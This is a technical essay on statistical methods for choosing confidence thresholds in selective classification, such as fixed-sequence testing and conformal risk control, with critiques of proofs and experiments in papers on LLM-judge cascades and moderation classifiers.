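The binary search would take three steps, each testing a threshold at the 3.3% level. It would test 0.85 first, which fails, and end at 0.90, the same threshold as Bonferroni gives. The lowest safe threshold is 0.80.

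In this example, the chance of a false certificate is far below δ. The first unsafe threshold, 0.75, has a true risk of 12.5% and would pass its test in only about 0.5% of samples. The chance of a false certificate gets close to δ only when the first unsafe threshold is barely unsafe. A finer list of candidates makes that more likely, but it also lets the procedure stop closer to 0.80. Under fixed-sequence testing, extra candidates don't make any single test harder, but each adds a test that the procedure must pass before it can reach lower thresholds.

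### When lower thresholds can only add errors

For some error rates, fixed-sequence testing can use a continuous range of cut-offs, so the user doesn't need a list of candidates. In the earlier cancer example, lowering the cut-off can only add errors, so the upper confidence bound crosses α once. If the lowest cut-off that passes is unsafe, every stricter cut-off has passed too, including those just on the unsafe side of the point where the true risk equals α. With a bound that is valid at one fixed cut-off, this happens with probability at most δ.

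As the threshold is lowered, the empirical selective risk can fall again even if the true risk rises steadily, so a user who takes the lowest passing threshold may skip over several that failed. In the example at the start of this section, every case had the same error probability, so the true risk never fell, yet the search produced a false certificate in 30% of samples. Knowing that the risk is monotone helps only if the user also stops at the first failure.

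### When the sequence stops at once

Fixed-sequence testing can fail at the first step because the strictest thresholds may accept too few cases to pass, however accurate the model is. Suppose the user in the six-threshold example adds a seventh candidate, 0.99, at the top of the list, and about ten cases reach it. Even if the model gets them all right, the p-value is 35%, so the test fails and the procedure ends without certifying any threshold, despite the good results at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85.

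The cleanest solution is to start the list at a lower threshold. The user can estimate from the training data, or from any separate set of scores, how many calibration cases will reach each threshold, and start where that number is well above the minimum. This choice doesn't use the calibration labels, so the proof applies unchanged.

A common alternative is to count the accepted cases in the calibration set and drop the thresholds with too few. Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped those with fewer than 25, and Messoudi and Mansar followed them. This screening needs its own justification, even though the count uses only scores, not labels. The proof relies on λ⁰ being the same in every sample, and the screening may remove λ⁰ in some samples and keep it in others.

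The guarantee still holds if the risk rises as the threshold falls. Once the screening has removed an unsafe threshold, the cases that lower thresholds add have an average error rate above α, so the next test still passes with probability at most δ. This argument fails if the highest scores are the least reliable, because a sample that happens to contain few of those unreliable cases will both trigger the screening and make the next threshold look better than it is. The failure rate could then be somewhat above δ, though probably not by much in most applications.

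Another option is to start from several thresholds. *I-CALM* (2026), which deals with language models that can decline to answer, fixes L starting points in advance and runs a sequence of tests from each at level δ/L. A sequence that fails immediately doesn't affect the others, and a union bound over the L sequences gives the guarantee. With starts at 0.99 and 0.90, each test in the example has a level of 5%. The sequence from 0.99 fails at once, and the one from 0.90 certifies 0.90 but fails at 0.85, where the p-value is 6.0%. The extra start lets the procedure certify a threshold instead of none, but coverage is ten percentage points lower than when starting at 0.95.

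Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a more flexible scheme that gives each candidate a share of δ and reassigns that share if the candidate passes. In the simplest version, the fallback procedure, the share goes to the next candidate in line. With seven candidates, each starts with 1.4%. The threshold 0.99 fails, so its share is lost. Then 0.95 passes, and its share is added to that of 0.90, which passes at 2.9%. The next threshold, 0.85, narrowly fails at 4.3%. The result is again 0.90, but the user didn't have to guess where to start.

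With several cut-offs, there may be no obvious order in which to test the settings. In that case, Angelopoulos and colleagues split the labelled data, use one part to find a promising sequence of settings, and test that sequence on the other part. The guarantee holds because the labels used for testing did not influence the order.

If the sequence fails at 0.99, the user can't start again at 0.95 with the full δ, or skip a failed threshold because the next one looks better. Either move gives the test procedure another chance to accept an unsafe threshold. A user who wants the option of one restart has to plan for it in advance and run both sequences at δ/2.

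### Two applications from late 2026

Messoudi and Mansar (October 2026) applied fixed-sequence testing to the yes-or-no decisions described earlier. For messages sent to a chatbot, the scores estimate how likely a message is to be harmful, so confidence that it is harmless is one minus the score. The procedure runs as follows:

1. On separate data, sort the scores and take up to 200 points between neighbouring ones as candidate thresholds.
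2. Order the candidates from the strictest, which lets the fewest messages through, to the most lenient.
3. For each candidate, count the calibration messages it lets through and how many of those are harmful, and compute the binomial p-value.
4. Stop at the first p-value above δ = 0.10, and use the most lenient threshold that passed.
5. If none passed, block everything.

The procedure found a threshold for only 10 of 47 combinations of model and dataset with a 5% limit, and for 36 with a 50% limit.

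Where the test did find a threshold, it let through fewer harmless messages than the point-estimate rule, but the size of the drop varied widely. With a 15% limit on the harmful share of messages let through, a commercial model called Jev let through 98.1% of harmless messages in one moderation dataset under the point-estimate rule, and 16.2% of what it let through was harmful. The tested threshold reduced the harmful share to 12.8% and still let through 96.8% of harmless messages. In a second dataset, where two-thirds of messages were harmful, the point-estimate rule let through 85.3% of harmless messages, with a harmful share of 23.1%. The tested threshold reduced that share to 11.7% but let through only 67.0% of harmless messages.

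*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) used a Bonferroni correction to compare five confidence scores for a network that labels small photographs with 92.9% accuracy. Each score had 21 candidate thresholds, chosen on separate data, and was tested with three sizes of calibration set, which made 315 rules in total. Gogulapati computed a Clopper–Pearson upper bound for each rule at level 0.05/315, so that all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability at least 95%. The scores can therefore be compared fairly, because the guarantee covers whichever one turns out best.

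For the best-known alternative to the top probability, the entropy of the network's output (a measure of how spread out its probabilities are), coverage at a 5% target depended on the number of labels:

| Calibration images | Coverage on test images |
|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% |
| 500 | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% |

With 250 images, the rule barely had enough accepted images to certify a 5% target. At this level of correction, a threshold needs at least 171 accepted images with no errors, and accepting 70.8% of 250 gives about 177. At this sample size, the rule certified no threshold for two scores based on the distance between an image's internal representation and the average for its predicted class. These scores ranked errors less well, so a few mistakes among the most confident images were enough to prevent certification.

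With 1,000 calibration images, the entropy rule's error rate on the test set was 2.05%, well under the 5% limit. Gogulapati attributes this to the correction for testing 315 rules and suggests that a sequential test might do better, but did not try one. A rough calculation supports this. At 90% coverage, the error rate on the test set was 3.1%, which would mean about 28 errors among 900 accepted calibration images. The Bonferroni test allows about 22 errors, while a single test at δ = 0.05 allows about 33. A user who had chosen entropy beforehand and tested its thresholds in order would therefore probably have reached 90% coverage with the same labels.

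## Whether the guarantee needs error to fall as confidence rises

The proof for fixed-sequence testing works with any confidence score, but two papers on language models as judges could lead readers to think that error must fall as confidence rises. Jung and colleagues justify using the method by saying that risk is "near-monotonic". Jin and colleagues reran the method with newer judges, found success rates as low as 37%, and attributed the low rates to scores that break this condition.

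### Monotone selective risk

Selective risk is monotone if R(λ) never falls as the threshold falls, so that accepting less confident answers never lowers the error rate. In this invented population it is not monotone, because the judge is overconfident on its highest-scoring cases:

| Score | Share of cases | Error rate at this score | Coverage with λ set here | R(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
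| 0.8 | 40% | 1% | 60% | 5.7% |
| 0.7 | 40% | 30% | 100% | 15.4% |

Only λ = 0.8 meets the 10% error target. Suppose a user has 500 calibration cases and tests thresholds from the highest down with δ = 0.10. About 100 cases have confidence of at least 0.9, and about 15 of those are errors, but λ = 0.9 passes only with five or fewer. The procedure almost always stops there and the classifier answers nothing, although λ = 0.8 would have passed about nine times in ten. The guarantee still holds, but the user loses the 60% coverage available at λ = 0.8.

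Requiring selective risk R(λ) to be monotone is weaker than requiring error to fall with every rise in confidence. As the threshold λ drops, R(λ) falls only if the newly accepted cases have a lower error rate than the cases already accepted. For example, four equal groups with error rates of 2%, 12%, 8% and 30%, from most to least confident, give selective risks of 2%, 7%, 7.3% and 13%, which rise throughout even though the third group has a lower error rate than the second. Jin and colleagues plot GPT-4's agreement with people at separate levels of confidence and find that it doesn't always rise, but that alone doesn't show that selective risk is non-monotone. Their plot for Llama3-8B on Chatbot Arena is better evidence because it shows that agreement among all cases above the threshold can fall as the threshold rises.

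### The proof and its missing step

The theorem of Jung and colleagues concerns the threshold

λ̂ = inf{λ : R̂⁺(λ′) ≤ α for all λ′ ≥ λ},

where R̂⁺(λ) is the exact binomial upper bound on the risk at λ. According to the theorem, R(λ̂) ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof in their appendix has three steps:

1. At a threshold λ, the number of errors among the n(λ) accepted cases follows the distribution Bin(n(λ), R(λ)).
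2. The bound R̂⁺(λ) is below the true risk only when the sample has unusually few errors, which happens with probability at most δ. So P(R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ)) ≥ 1 − δ.
3. By definition, R̂⁺(λ̂) ≤ α. Therefore P(R(λ̂) ≤ R̂⁺(λ̂) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first two steps are correct for a λ fixed in advance. The third step applies their result to λ̂, which depends on the calibration labels, so it needs a further argument.

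The proof never uses monotonicity. The only fact it uses about λ̂ is that its bound is at most α, which is true of every threshold that passes. The same three steps would therefore "prove" that a user can test every threshold without correction and keep any that passes, which is false. So the proof is incomplete, but the theorem is true for a list of thresholds fixed in advance.

Because of the stopping rule, λ̂ can be unsafe only if the first unsafe threshold in the testing order passed its test. That threshold is fixed, so step 2 applies to it, which supplies the missing step. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the chance of certifying any unsafe threshold equals the chance that this one passes.

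Two other papers give this argument explicitly. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026), which is about safety checks on power grids, assumes nothing about the score in its proof. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) adds that monotonicity matters only for interpreting the result and for how many good thresholds the scan can certify.

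The repaired proof reaches a slightly weaker conclusion than step 3. It shows that R(λ̂) is at most α, but not that it is below the computed bound R̂⁺(λ̂). If the bound at the chosen threshold is 8% and the target is 10%, the user can claim only that the error is at most 10%.

### Two readings of "the last time"

Jung and colleagues describe testing thresholds from the largest downwards and stopping "at the last time" the bound is below the target. This could mean stopping just before the first failure, or testing every threshold and taking the lowest that passes, even if higher ones failed. Their formula, which Jin and colleagues repeat, supports the first reading because it requires every higher threshold to pass. A programmer working only from the sentence could easily implement the second.

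The second reading, which takes the last threshold to pass, can certify unsafe thresholds more often than δ allows. Suppose there are three candidate thresholds, which accept 22, 200 and 2,000 calibration cases, and the true risk is just above 10% at each. With α = δ = 0.10, the tests allow at most 0, 14 and 182 errors. A sample with 3 errors in the first 22 cases, 14 in the first 200 and 205 in all 2,000 passes only the second test. Stopping at the first failure certifies nothing, while taking the last pass certifies the second threshold, which is unsafe. Over many samples, stopping at the first failure certifies an unsafe threshold 9.8% of the time, and taking the last pass does so about 24% of the time.

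The excess risk in this example is tiny, as it typically is, because a threshold with risk well above the target rarely passes under either rule. If risk rises steeply past the target, only the first unsafe threshold has much chance of passing, so the two rules fail at almost the same rate. That may be why near-monotonic risk seems to justify the procedure. It does help the last-pass rule, but it isn't enough to prove the guarantee.

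The last-pass rule is also tempting because it recovers coverage. In the overconfident population above, it would nearly always choose λ = 0.8, which is the right choice. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* reports that an earlier version of its code mistakenly searched the full list without the stopping rule, and that its published results use a corrected version.

Taken literally, the first-failure formula also has trouble when too few cases reach the strict thresholds. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), on software that silences alarms in intensive care, found that the strictest threshold silenced nothing in 15 of 18 runs, so a test starting there would stop at once. An earlier version of the software used such a test and certified none of 45 combinations of data split and error limit.

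Jung and colleagues give 0.999 as an example starting threshold. With an 85% agreement target and three judges, the first test needs at least 21 calibration cases at or above the starting threshold, all of them correct. Their cascade answered many cases, so either the judges' scores were often that high or the program did something the formula leaves out, such as starting lower, but the paper doesn't make clear which.

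A better testing order can also recover coverage without weakening the guarantee. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, the candidates are schedules of checks, and these schedules have no natural order. Testing them in an order learned from separate data certified a schedule in 23 of 300 trials with one learned order and 22 of 300 with another. The Bonferroni correction did not certify a schedule in any trial.

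### Three judges and one calibration set

Jung and colleagues test each of the cascade's three judges at level δ/3. The cascade's disagreement rate is an average of the three judges' rates, weighted by how many cases each answers, so it can't exceed the highest of them. If each judge's rate exceeds the target with probability at most δ/3, then by the union bound the cascade's rate exceeds it with probability at most δ. Testing at δ/3 is stricter, so for a target of 85% agreement, the minimum number of error-free cases rises from 15 for a single judge tested at δ to 21 for each of the three.

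The second judge sees only cases on which the first abstained, so its calibration set is the part of the original 500 that the first judge left unanswered. The published proof treats this remainder as a fresh sample, but it isn't quite one, because the labels used to set the first judge's threshold also determined which cases were left.

With first-failure testing, the overlap is small. Suppose the first judge passes the test at a threshold of 0.90 and fails at 0.89. That result depends only on cases scoring 0.89 or more, so the cases below 0.89 are still a fair sample of cases with those scores. The cases between 0.89 and 0.90 also go to the second judge, but they aren't a fair sample because they contributed to the failure at 0.89. They probably contain more of the first judge's errors than usual.

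This can bias the second judge's test in either direction. There are only two possible answers, so when the judges disagree and the first is wrong, the second is right. An excess of such cases makes the second judge look more accurate than it is. If both judges tend to make the same mistakes, it looks less accurate than it is. If the thresholds are closely spaced, the gap between 0.89 and 0.90 might contain one or two cases, and the effect would be negligible. The effect could be larger if the first judge fails at its first threshold, because every case above that threshold is then affected. Under the last-pass rule, the first judge's threshold depends on labels all the way down the list.

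So the proof for the cascade has a second gap, probably a minor one. A separate calibration set for each judge would close it but require more labels. Excluding the affected cases from the second judge's calibration set, and having the cascade abstain on such cases in use, would also close it. The second judge's test is then valid whatever threshold the first judge gets, and the same precaution works for the third.

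### Lower success rates with newer judges

Jin and colleagues (ICML 2026) used 500 calibration labels, δ = 0.1, a target of 85% agreement and 1,000 random splits per setting. Their first cascade runs from Llama3-8B to Qwen2.5-72B to GPT-OSS-120B, and their second from Mistral-7B to Llama3-70B to GPT-OSS-120B. They added HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, to three datasets used in earlier work.

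They also trained a new confidence score. They used the same simulated annotators, but prompted the judge with every non-empty subset of each annotator's examples, which comes to 155 prompts per case with five annotators and five examples each. A small neural network turns the resulting probabilities into one score. They trained it on pairs of cases, one where the judge agreed with people and one where it didn't, to score the first higher by some margin. Training used about 3,000 extra examples per dataset, six times the size of the calibration set.

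The table gives success rates, with coverage in brackets. "Plain probability" is the probability the judge gives its pick.

| Dataset | Cascade | Plain probability | Simulated Annotators | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | first | 86.9% (37.6%) | 90.8% (34.1%) | 94.8% (38.4%) |
| HH-RLHF | first | 0.0% (58.6%) | 46.9% (31.0%) | 51.6% (36.9%) |
| Chatbot Arena | first | 87.1% (56.2%) | 90.2% (51.8%) | 92.7% (56.4%) |
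| TL;DR | first | 74.9% (43.8%) | 73.6% (45.8%) | 79.2% (47.6%) |
| AlpacaEval | second | 64.7% (54.5%) | 72.8% (52.6%) | 82.1% (54.5%) |
| HH-RLHF | second | 0.0% (72.3%) | 37.0% (42.5%) | 42.8% (47.2%) |
| Chatbot Arena | second | 72.3% (83.6%) | 74.0% (84.8%) | 77.9% (85.2%) |
| TL;DR | second | 59.6% (55.4%) | 59.0% (58.9%) | 64.3% (58.9%) |

The learned score beat Simulated Annotators in all eight settings, by 2.5 to 9.3 percentage points, usually with slightly higher coverage. But it didn't raise any setting from below 90% to above 90%.

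### Does broken monotonicity explain them?

Jin and colleagues argue that the tests rely on monotone risk, meaning that error falls as confidence rises. They also argue that existing scores violate this condition and that a better ranking of cases restores it. The first claim is wrong if the program stopped at the first failed test, because non-monotone risk would then lower coverage but leave the guarantee intact.

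The paper's own ranking figures don't fit the explanation well either. They give the share of pairs in which a score ranks a case of disagreement above a case of agreement. For Qwen2.5-72B with Simulated Annotators, that share was 39.2% on AlpacaEval and 36.8% on HH-RLHF. The ranking was slightly worse on AlpacaEval, yet the cascade succeeded in 90.8% of runs there, compared with 46.9% on HH-RLHF. Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, in the second cascade, show the same pattern.

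A simulation in the paper links poor ranking to agreement that doesn't always rise with confidence. Each simulated case has a true probability of agreement, and its confidence is that probability plus random noise. More noise produced more misranked pairs and more dips in the agreement curve. But if the noise is normally distributed, a higher score still means a higher average chance of agreement at any noise level. The true curve then has no dips, so those in the simulation must come from the limited number of cases. The simulation also doesn't choose a threshold, so it can't show that misranking makes the tests fail.

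The explanation could be partly right because of how the experiment counts runs that answer nothing. The guarantee holds in such runs, but Jung and colleagues apparently counted them as failures. Overconfident scores could make many runs stop at the first threshold and answer nothing, which would lower the measured success rate. This might account for much of the HH-RLHF result with Simulated Annotators, where average coverage was only 31.0%.

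Runs that answered nothing can't account for all the failures in the table. With plain probabilities on HH-RLHF, the first cascade answered 58.6% of cases on average and met the target in none of the 1,000 runs. Coverage can't exceed 100% in any run, so at least 58.6% of runs must have answered something and missed the target. For the second cascade, at least 72.3% of runs must have done so. A valid test would allow at most 10% of runs to miss. On Chatbot Arena, the second cascade with Simulated Annotators had average coverage of 84.8% and met the target in 74.0% of runs, so at least 10.8% of runs, and probably many more, must have answered something and missed.

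### Other explanations

Test-set noise might explain part of the shortfall in the milder settings, but it can't produce 1,000 failures out of 1,000 if most of the thresholds are safe.

The last-pass rule would produce violations, though probably not this many. In roughly the worst case for this rule, the risk is just above 15% at every threshold. If each judge also searched all 500 cases at level δ/3, a rough calculation gives an unsafe certificate in about 18% of runs per judge and at most 45% of runs for the cascade. Reusing the calibration set is an even less likely explanation, since Jung and colleagues also reused theirs and reported success rates above 90%.

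An implementation error would explain the zeros better. A program that tests thresholds starting at 0.999 might return 0.999 even when that threshold fails, instead of abstaining on every case. Plain probabilities from an overconfident judge are often above 0.999, so the cascade would answer a large share of cases at that failed threshold and miss the target nearly every time. Simulated Annotators gives fewer extreme scores, so the error would affect it less.

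This is a guess, and neither paper reports the thresholds chosen in each run. A better score would raise success rates under most of these explanations, including this one, because it leaves fewer errors above whatever threshold the program picks. So the improvement from the learned score doesn't show that monotonicity was the problem.

Jin and colleagues have released their code, so the question should be fairly easy to settle. Someone could rerun the HH-RLHF experiment with an explicit stop at the first failure, count empty runs separately, and record whether each returned threshold had passed its test. If violations are still well above 10%, the most likely remaining cause is a difference between the calibration and test cases.

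## What the point estimate does deliver: the right error rate on average

If about half of calibration runs miss the target, the other half come in under it. For a user who cares about total errors over many runs, the two roughly cancel. The point-estimate rule also leaves almost no permitted coverage unused. In the example with evenly spread scores and 500 labels, the best threshold answers 40% of cases, and the rule answers about 41% on average. Fixed-sequence testing answered 30% on the sample shown earlier. (Several of the worked numbers in this section are approximations.)

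### Selective risk as an average loss

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a threshold so that the expected loss on a new case is at most α. Selective risk doesn't fit this directly because it is a ratio, errors divided by answers. Angelopoulos gets around this with the loss

ℓ(λ) = 1{answered and wrong} − α · 1{answered} + α,

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs 0 and an abstention costs α. The expected loss is at most α exactly when P(answered and wrong) ≤ α · P(answered), which is the same as R(λ) ≤ α. In the calibration set, the average loss is at most α exactly when the running sum S(j) is at most zero. The point-estimate rule therefore takes the smallest threshold whose average loss is at most α.

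This is almost the algorithm that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proposed. Their version adds one imaginary case with the largest possible loss, B, and takes the smallest λ for which

(sum of the n calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

For the loss above, B is 1, and the running sum has to reach −(1 − α) instead of zero. At a 10% target, that is −0.9.

They prove that the expected loss on a new case is then at most α, provided that no case's loss ever rises as λ rises. The proof has three steps:

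1. Suppose we knew the new case's label and chose a threshold λ′ from all n + 1 cases, so that their average loss was at most α. Under exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss at λ′ is also at most α.
2. The actual rule assumes the worst loss for the new case, so its threshold λ̂ is at least as strict as λ′.
3. A stricter threshold can't increase the loss, so the expected loss at λ̂ is at most α too.

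The third step fails for selective classification. Raising the threshold past a wrong answer lowers its loss from 1 to 0.10, but raising it past a right answer increases its loss from 0 to 0.10. The loss is therefore not monotone in the threshold, even if selective risk rises steadily as the threshold falls.

If the losses are not monotone, the method can fail badly. In a counterexample from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the expected loss can be made arbitrarily close to B. Every threshold except the strictest has the same excessive risk, and the losses at different thresholds are independent, so a long enough list of thresholds will contain one that looks good by luck. With 20 calibration cases, a true risk of 30% and a 10% target, the expected loss is 2% with 10 such thresholds, 16% with 100 and 30% with 1,000. Real confidence thresholds are much less dangerous because neighbouring thresholds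 accept nearly the same cases.

### How far one case can move the threshold

Angelopoulos's 2026 paper replaces monotonicity with stability, a measure of how much the result changes when one case is removed. Suppose we choose a full-sample threshold from all n + 1 cases, the n calibration cases plus the new one. We then remove each case in turn, choose a threshold from the other n, and record the loss on the removed case. The average of these losses has the same expected value as the loss on the new case, because any of the n + 1 could have been the new one. If this average exceeds the average loss at the full-sample threshold by at most β in expectation, the expected loss on the new case is at most α + β.

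For the point-estimate rule, a removed case's loss changes only if the cut-off moves past that case. Let K be the largest number of places the cut-off moves in the sorted list when any one case is removed. At most K cases on either side of the cut-off can change, each by at most max(α, 1 − α), so

expected loss ≤ α + 2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[K] / (n + 1).

K is small when the running sum climbs steeply past the cut-off. Removing an error lowers the sum by 0.9 from that point on, so the cut-off can move as far as the last place where the sum was 0.9 or less. In the evenly spread example, the sum climbs by about 0.1 per case near λ*, and K averages roughly ten. With 500 labels, the formula allows an excess loss of about 0.036. The actual excess is only about 0.003, partly because most of the cases the cut-off passes are right answers, which add little to the loss.

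K is large when the running error rate stays close to α over a long stretch of the list. Angelopoulos bounds E[K] by the expected number of positions where this rate lies in a narrow band just above α. If the score ranks cases well, the rate should pass through this band quickly.

But that count can be too low if the risk curve approaches the target twice. Suppose the 100th case is the last one where the running sum is at or below zero, except that the sum later falls from well above zero to 0.5 at the 500th case. Removing one early error takes the sum at the 500th case below zero, and the cut-off jumps about 400 places, even if far fewer positions lie in the band. The proof counts only the positions that become acceptable, but the cut-off can also jump over positions that remain unacceptable. The point-estimate rule is therefore less dependable, even on average, for scores with a second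 dip in risk.

The bound also limits the expected loss ℓ, not the error rate among answers. To convert it, β has to be divided by coverage:

P(wrong | answered) ≤ α + β / P(answered).

The corollary in Angelopoulos's paper leaves out this division, which makes the guarantee look stronger than it is when coverage is low. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) also distinguishes a limit on expected loss from a limit on this ratio. Its method gives both a high-probability guarantee for the ratio and a lower bound on coverage.

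### The rule on ImageNet

Angelopoulos tried the rule on ImageNet with a standard network, ResNet-152, using the network's top probability as the confidence score. He set a target of 90% accuracy among answered images and used 1,000 calibration images and 100 resamplings of the data. To estimate β, he repeatedly sampled the calibration images with replacement and ran the removal procedure on each sample.

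The estimate was 0.006, which would correspond to one percentage point of selective risk if the network answered 60% of images. Average accuracy was just under 90% without any correction and just over 90% with the target tightened by 0.006. The tested rule, *Learn then Test* with δ = 0.1, was much more conservative, and its results varied more between resamplings.

Angelopoulos concludes that the uncorrected rule is essentially safe to use in this experiment. That is reasonable if "safe" refers to the average, but with an average so close to 90%, a large share of the individual thresholds presumably fell short of that level.

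### The worst case on a finite grid

Aldirawi, Li and Guo (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, make no assumption about stability. They consider m candidate thresholds fixed in advance and any loss between 0 and 1. If the strictest threshold has a true risk of at most α, the expected loss of the conformal rule exceeds α by at most

D = √(ln(2m) / (2n)) + 1 / (2√(2n · ln(2m))).

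The number of thresholds affects D only through its logarithm, so a finer grid increases D only slightly. With 1,000 calibration cases, D is 0.056 for 100 thresholds and 0.061 for 200. With 10,000 cases and 100 thresholds, D is 0.018.

They also prove a matching lower bound for this selection rule. For some populations, the excess is at least a constant times √(ln(m)/n), so no better analysis could remove this term for every population. A different rule might do better.

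With a good confidence score, the excess is likely to be far smaller than these worst-case figures. At 40% coverage, an excess loss of 0.056 would allow a selective risk 14 percentage points above the target. In the evenly spread example, the excess loss with 1,000 labels is only about 0.0014.

A user could subtract D from the target to cancel the excess. The theorem then requires the strictest threshold to meet the reduced target as well. This is impossible for the selective-classification loss, which is exactly α when the classifier answers nothing. The correction may still work well in practice, but the exact guarantee doesn't follow.

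### Methods that aim for the average

Linear expectation constraints, a method first released in December 2025, slightly change the point-estimate rule. *LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) takes the lowest threshold at which the running sum is at most −1. At a 10% target, ten right answers in a row are enough to accept a threshold, while the exact binomial test at δ = 0.10 needs 22.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Wang and colleagues used half of about 8,000 questions for calibration and averaged the results over 500 random splits. With a target error rate of 10% and the language model Qwen2.5-3B, their method had an average error rate of 9.87% and kept 60% of the right answers. Using a Clopper–Pearson bound with δ = 0.05 instead gave an average error rate of 8.78% and kept 52%.

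The method is meant to guarantee that, on average, an accepted answer is wrong with probability at most α. Wang and colleagues' theorem that this holds for any finite calibration set, assuming only exchangeability, is false. Their proof treats the new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases after the threshold has been chosen, although only the calibration cases determined the threshold.

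The uninformative score from earlier, which has a 30% error rate at every level of confidence, is a counterexample. In 2.8% of runs, the ten most confident calibration cases are all correct, and the method then accepts some new cases. An accepted answer has a 30% probability of being wrong, in these runs and in any others.

The same argument applies to any rule that sets its threshold from calibration cases alone. If the rule ever lets the classifier answer after it gets every calibration case right, the classifier will sometimes answer in this population, and 30% of those answers will be wrong. An exact average guarantee for accepted answers therefore needs some assumption about the scores or the risk curve. A high-probability guarantee doesn't, because it allows a fraction δ of runs to exceed the target error rate and counts runs with no accepted answers as successes.

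Lin and Dong's *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (August 2026) gives a weaker guarantee. Their method requires the average loss to meet the target at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. As the calibration set grows, the ratio of expected errors to expected answers ends up at or below α, provided coverage doesn't shrink to zero. They state that this guarantee doesn't apply to a finite sample or to a particular calibration run.

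Their experimental results are harder to use. With the correction as printed, the condition at the strictest threshold can't hold for targets below about 50% unless several cases tie for the highest score. Without such ties, the method would answer nothing at a 15% target, yet they report coverage of 42.6% to 62.1%. They also compare two rules that drop the requirement on stricter thresholds, one needing a running sum of about −0.85 and the other −1. These rules should choose nearly the same threshold, but on one dataset the reported violation rates are 65% and 25.5%.

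Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, obtain exact average guarantees by changing what they average. One of their methods limits the probability that a new case is both answered and wrong. Abstaining then costs nothing, so the loss is monotone and the three-step proof works. For right-or-wrong answers, the classifier answers a new case if

(1 + errors among calibration cases at least as confident) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

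This limits errors as a share of all cases, whether or not the classifier answers them. In the evenly spread example, a 10% limit of this kind allows 63% coverage in a large sample, with a selective risk of 15.8%. Bai and Jin recommend it for users with a fixed limit on total errors.

Their other method controls a quantity closer to selective risk. It takes a batch of new cases, decides which to answer, and keeps the expected share of answers that are wrong at or below α. This share counts as zero for a batch with no answers, which is why the uninformative score doesn't break the guarantee. The method needs the scores of the whole batch, so it doesn't produce one fixed threshold to use later.

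Another way to get an exact average guarantee is to allow answers that contain several labels, though this doesn't help a user who needs a single answer. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) first uses the scores to decide which cases to answer, then makes the sets of labels large enough to meet the error target. Adding labels to a set can only reduce its error, so monotonicity holds. The paper's other version, which has a high-probability guarantee, performed almost identically on two datasets and was slightly more conservative.

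### Which average is on target

"The average error rate" can mean total errors divided by total answers across runs, or the mean of each run's selective risk. The two differ because runs with lower thresholds answer more cases and so contribute more to the totals.

Suppose there are two kinds of calibration run, equally common, and each resulting threshold then handles 1,000 new cases:

| Calibration runs | Cases answered | Errors | Selective risk |
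|---|---|---|---|
| Half of runs | 400 | 28 | 7% |
| Other half | 600 | 72 | 12% |

Across both kinds of run, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, so the pooled error rate is 10%. The mean selective risk is 9.5%, and half of the runs exceed a 10% target by two percentage points. If the first kind of run had 32 errors instead of 28, the mean would be 10% and the pooled rate 10.4%.

In the evenly spread example with 500 labels, the point-estimate rule has a mean selective risk of about 10.2% and a pooled error rate of about 10.6%. With 5,000 labels, the pooled error rate exceeds the target by less than 0.1 percentage points. The best argument for using the rule to control the average is that the average's excess over the target shrinks as 1/n, while the typical distance between a single run's risk and the target shrinks only as 1/√n.

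A guarantee on average risk can hold exactly even when many individual runs exceed the target. One experiment by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues used a monotone loss, the share of a tumour's pixels that an image model missed. With a 10% target and 1,000 calibration images, the risk averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results were roughly normal, about 45% of splits exceeded the target.

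Aldirawi and colleagues counted such misses over 3,000 random splits, using 2,500 calibration images and a non-monotone loss for detecting objects in photographs. The standard conformal rule's average loss was close to the target of 0.33, but its loss exceeded the target in about 48% of splits. Angelopoulos's stability correction reduced that share only to about 45%, as expected, because it corrects the average loss. Lowering the target by D reduced the share to about 1% but raised the average number of objects reported per image from 5.1 to 8.7.

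### Many calibrations or one

If a company sets up a separate judge for each of 500 clients, with fresh labels for each, and pays a fixed amount for every wrong judgment, its costs depend on total errors. The point-estimate rule suits this company well, perhaps with a target of 9.5% to offset the small excess in the pooled error rate. A tested rule would make the company abstain on many more cases to protect individual clients from variation in error rates that hardly affects its total bill.

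The average may matter less to the clients, because each has only one threshold. With the original 10% target, about 56% of the thresholds would give a true error rate above 10%. If each contract sets a 10% limit, the company needs a guarantee for individual runs, even though it does hundreds of them.

A hospital that calibrates one system is in the same position as a single client. Using the threshold for longer doesn't average out a bad calibration run, because a true risk of 12% stays at 12% however many patients the system handles. Recalibrating each month with fresh labels would average out good and bad runs over time, but combining the new labels with the old ones would usually make better use of them.

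When the sample is large and the score ranks errors well, the one-half miss rate is little cause for worry, because any overshoot is likely to be small enough to be harmless.

A user who can tolerate a higher error rate can test against that rate. Suppose the user aims for 10% but would accept up to 12%. With 2,000 accepted cases and one threshold fixed in advance, an exact binomial test of the 12% limit at δ = 0.10 allows about 220 errors, while the point-estimate rule at 10% allows 200. The test is then more lenient than the point-estimate rule, and it still has at most a 10% chance of approving a threshold whose true error rate exceeds 12%.

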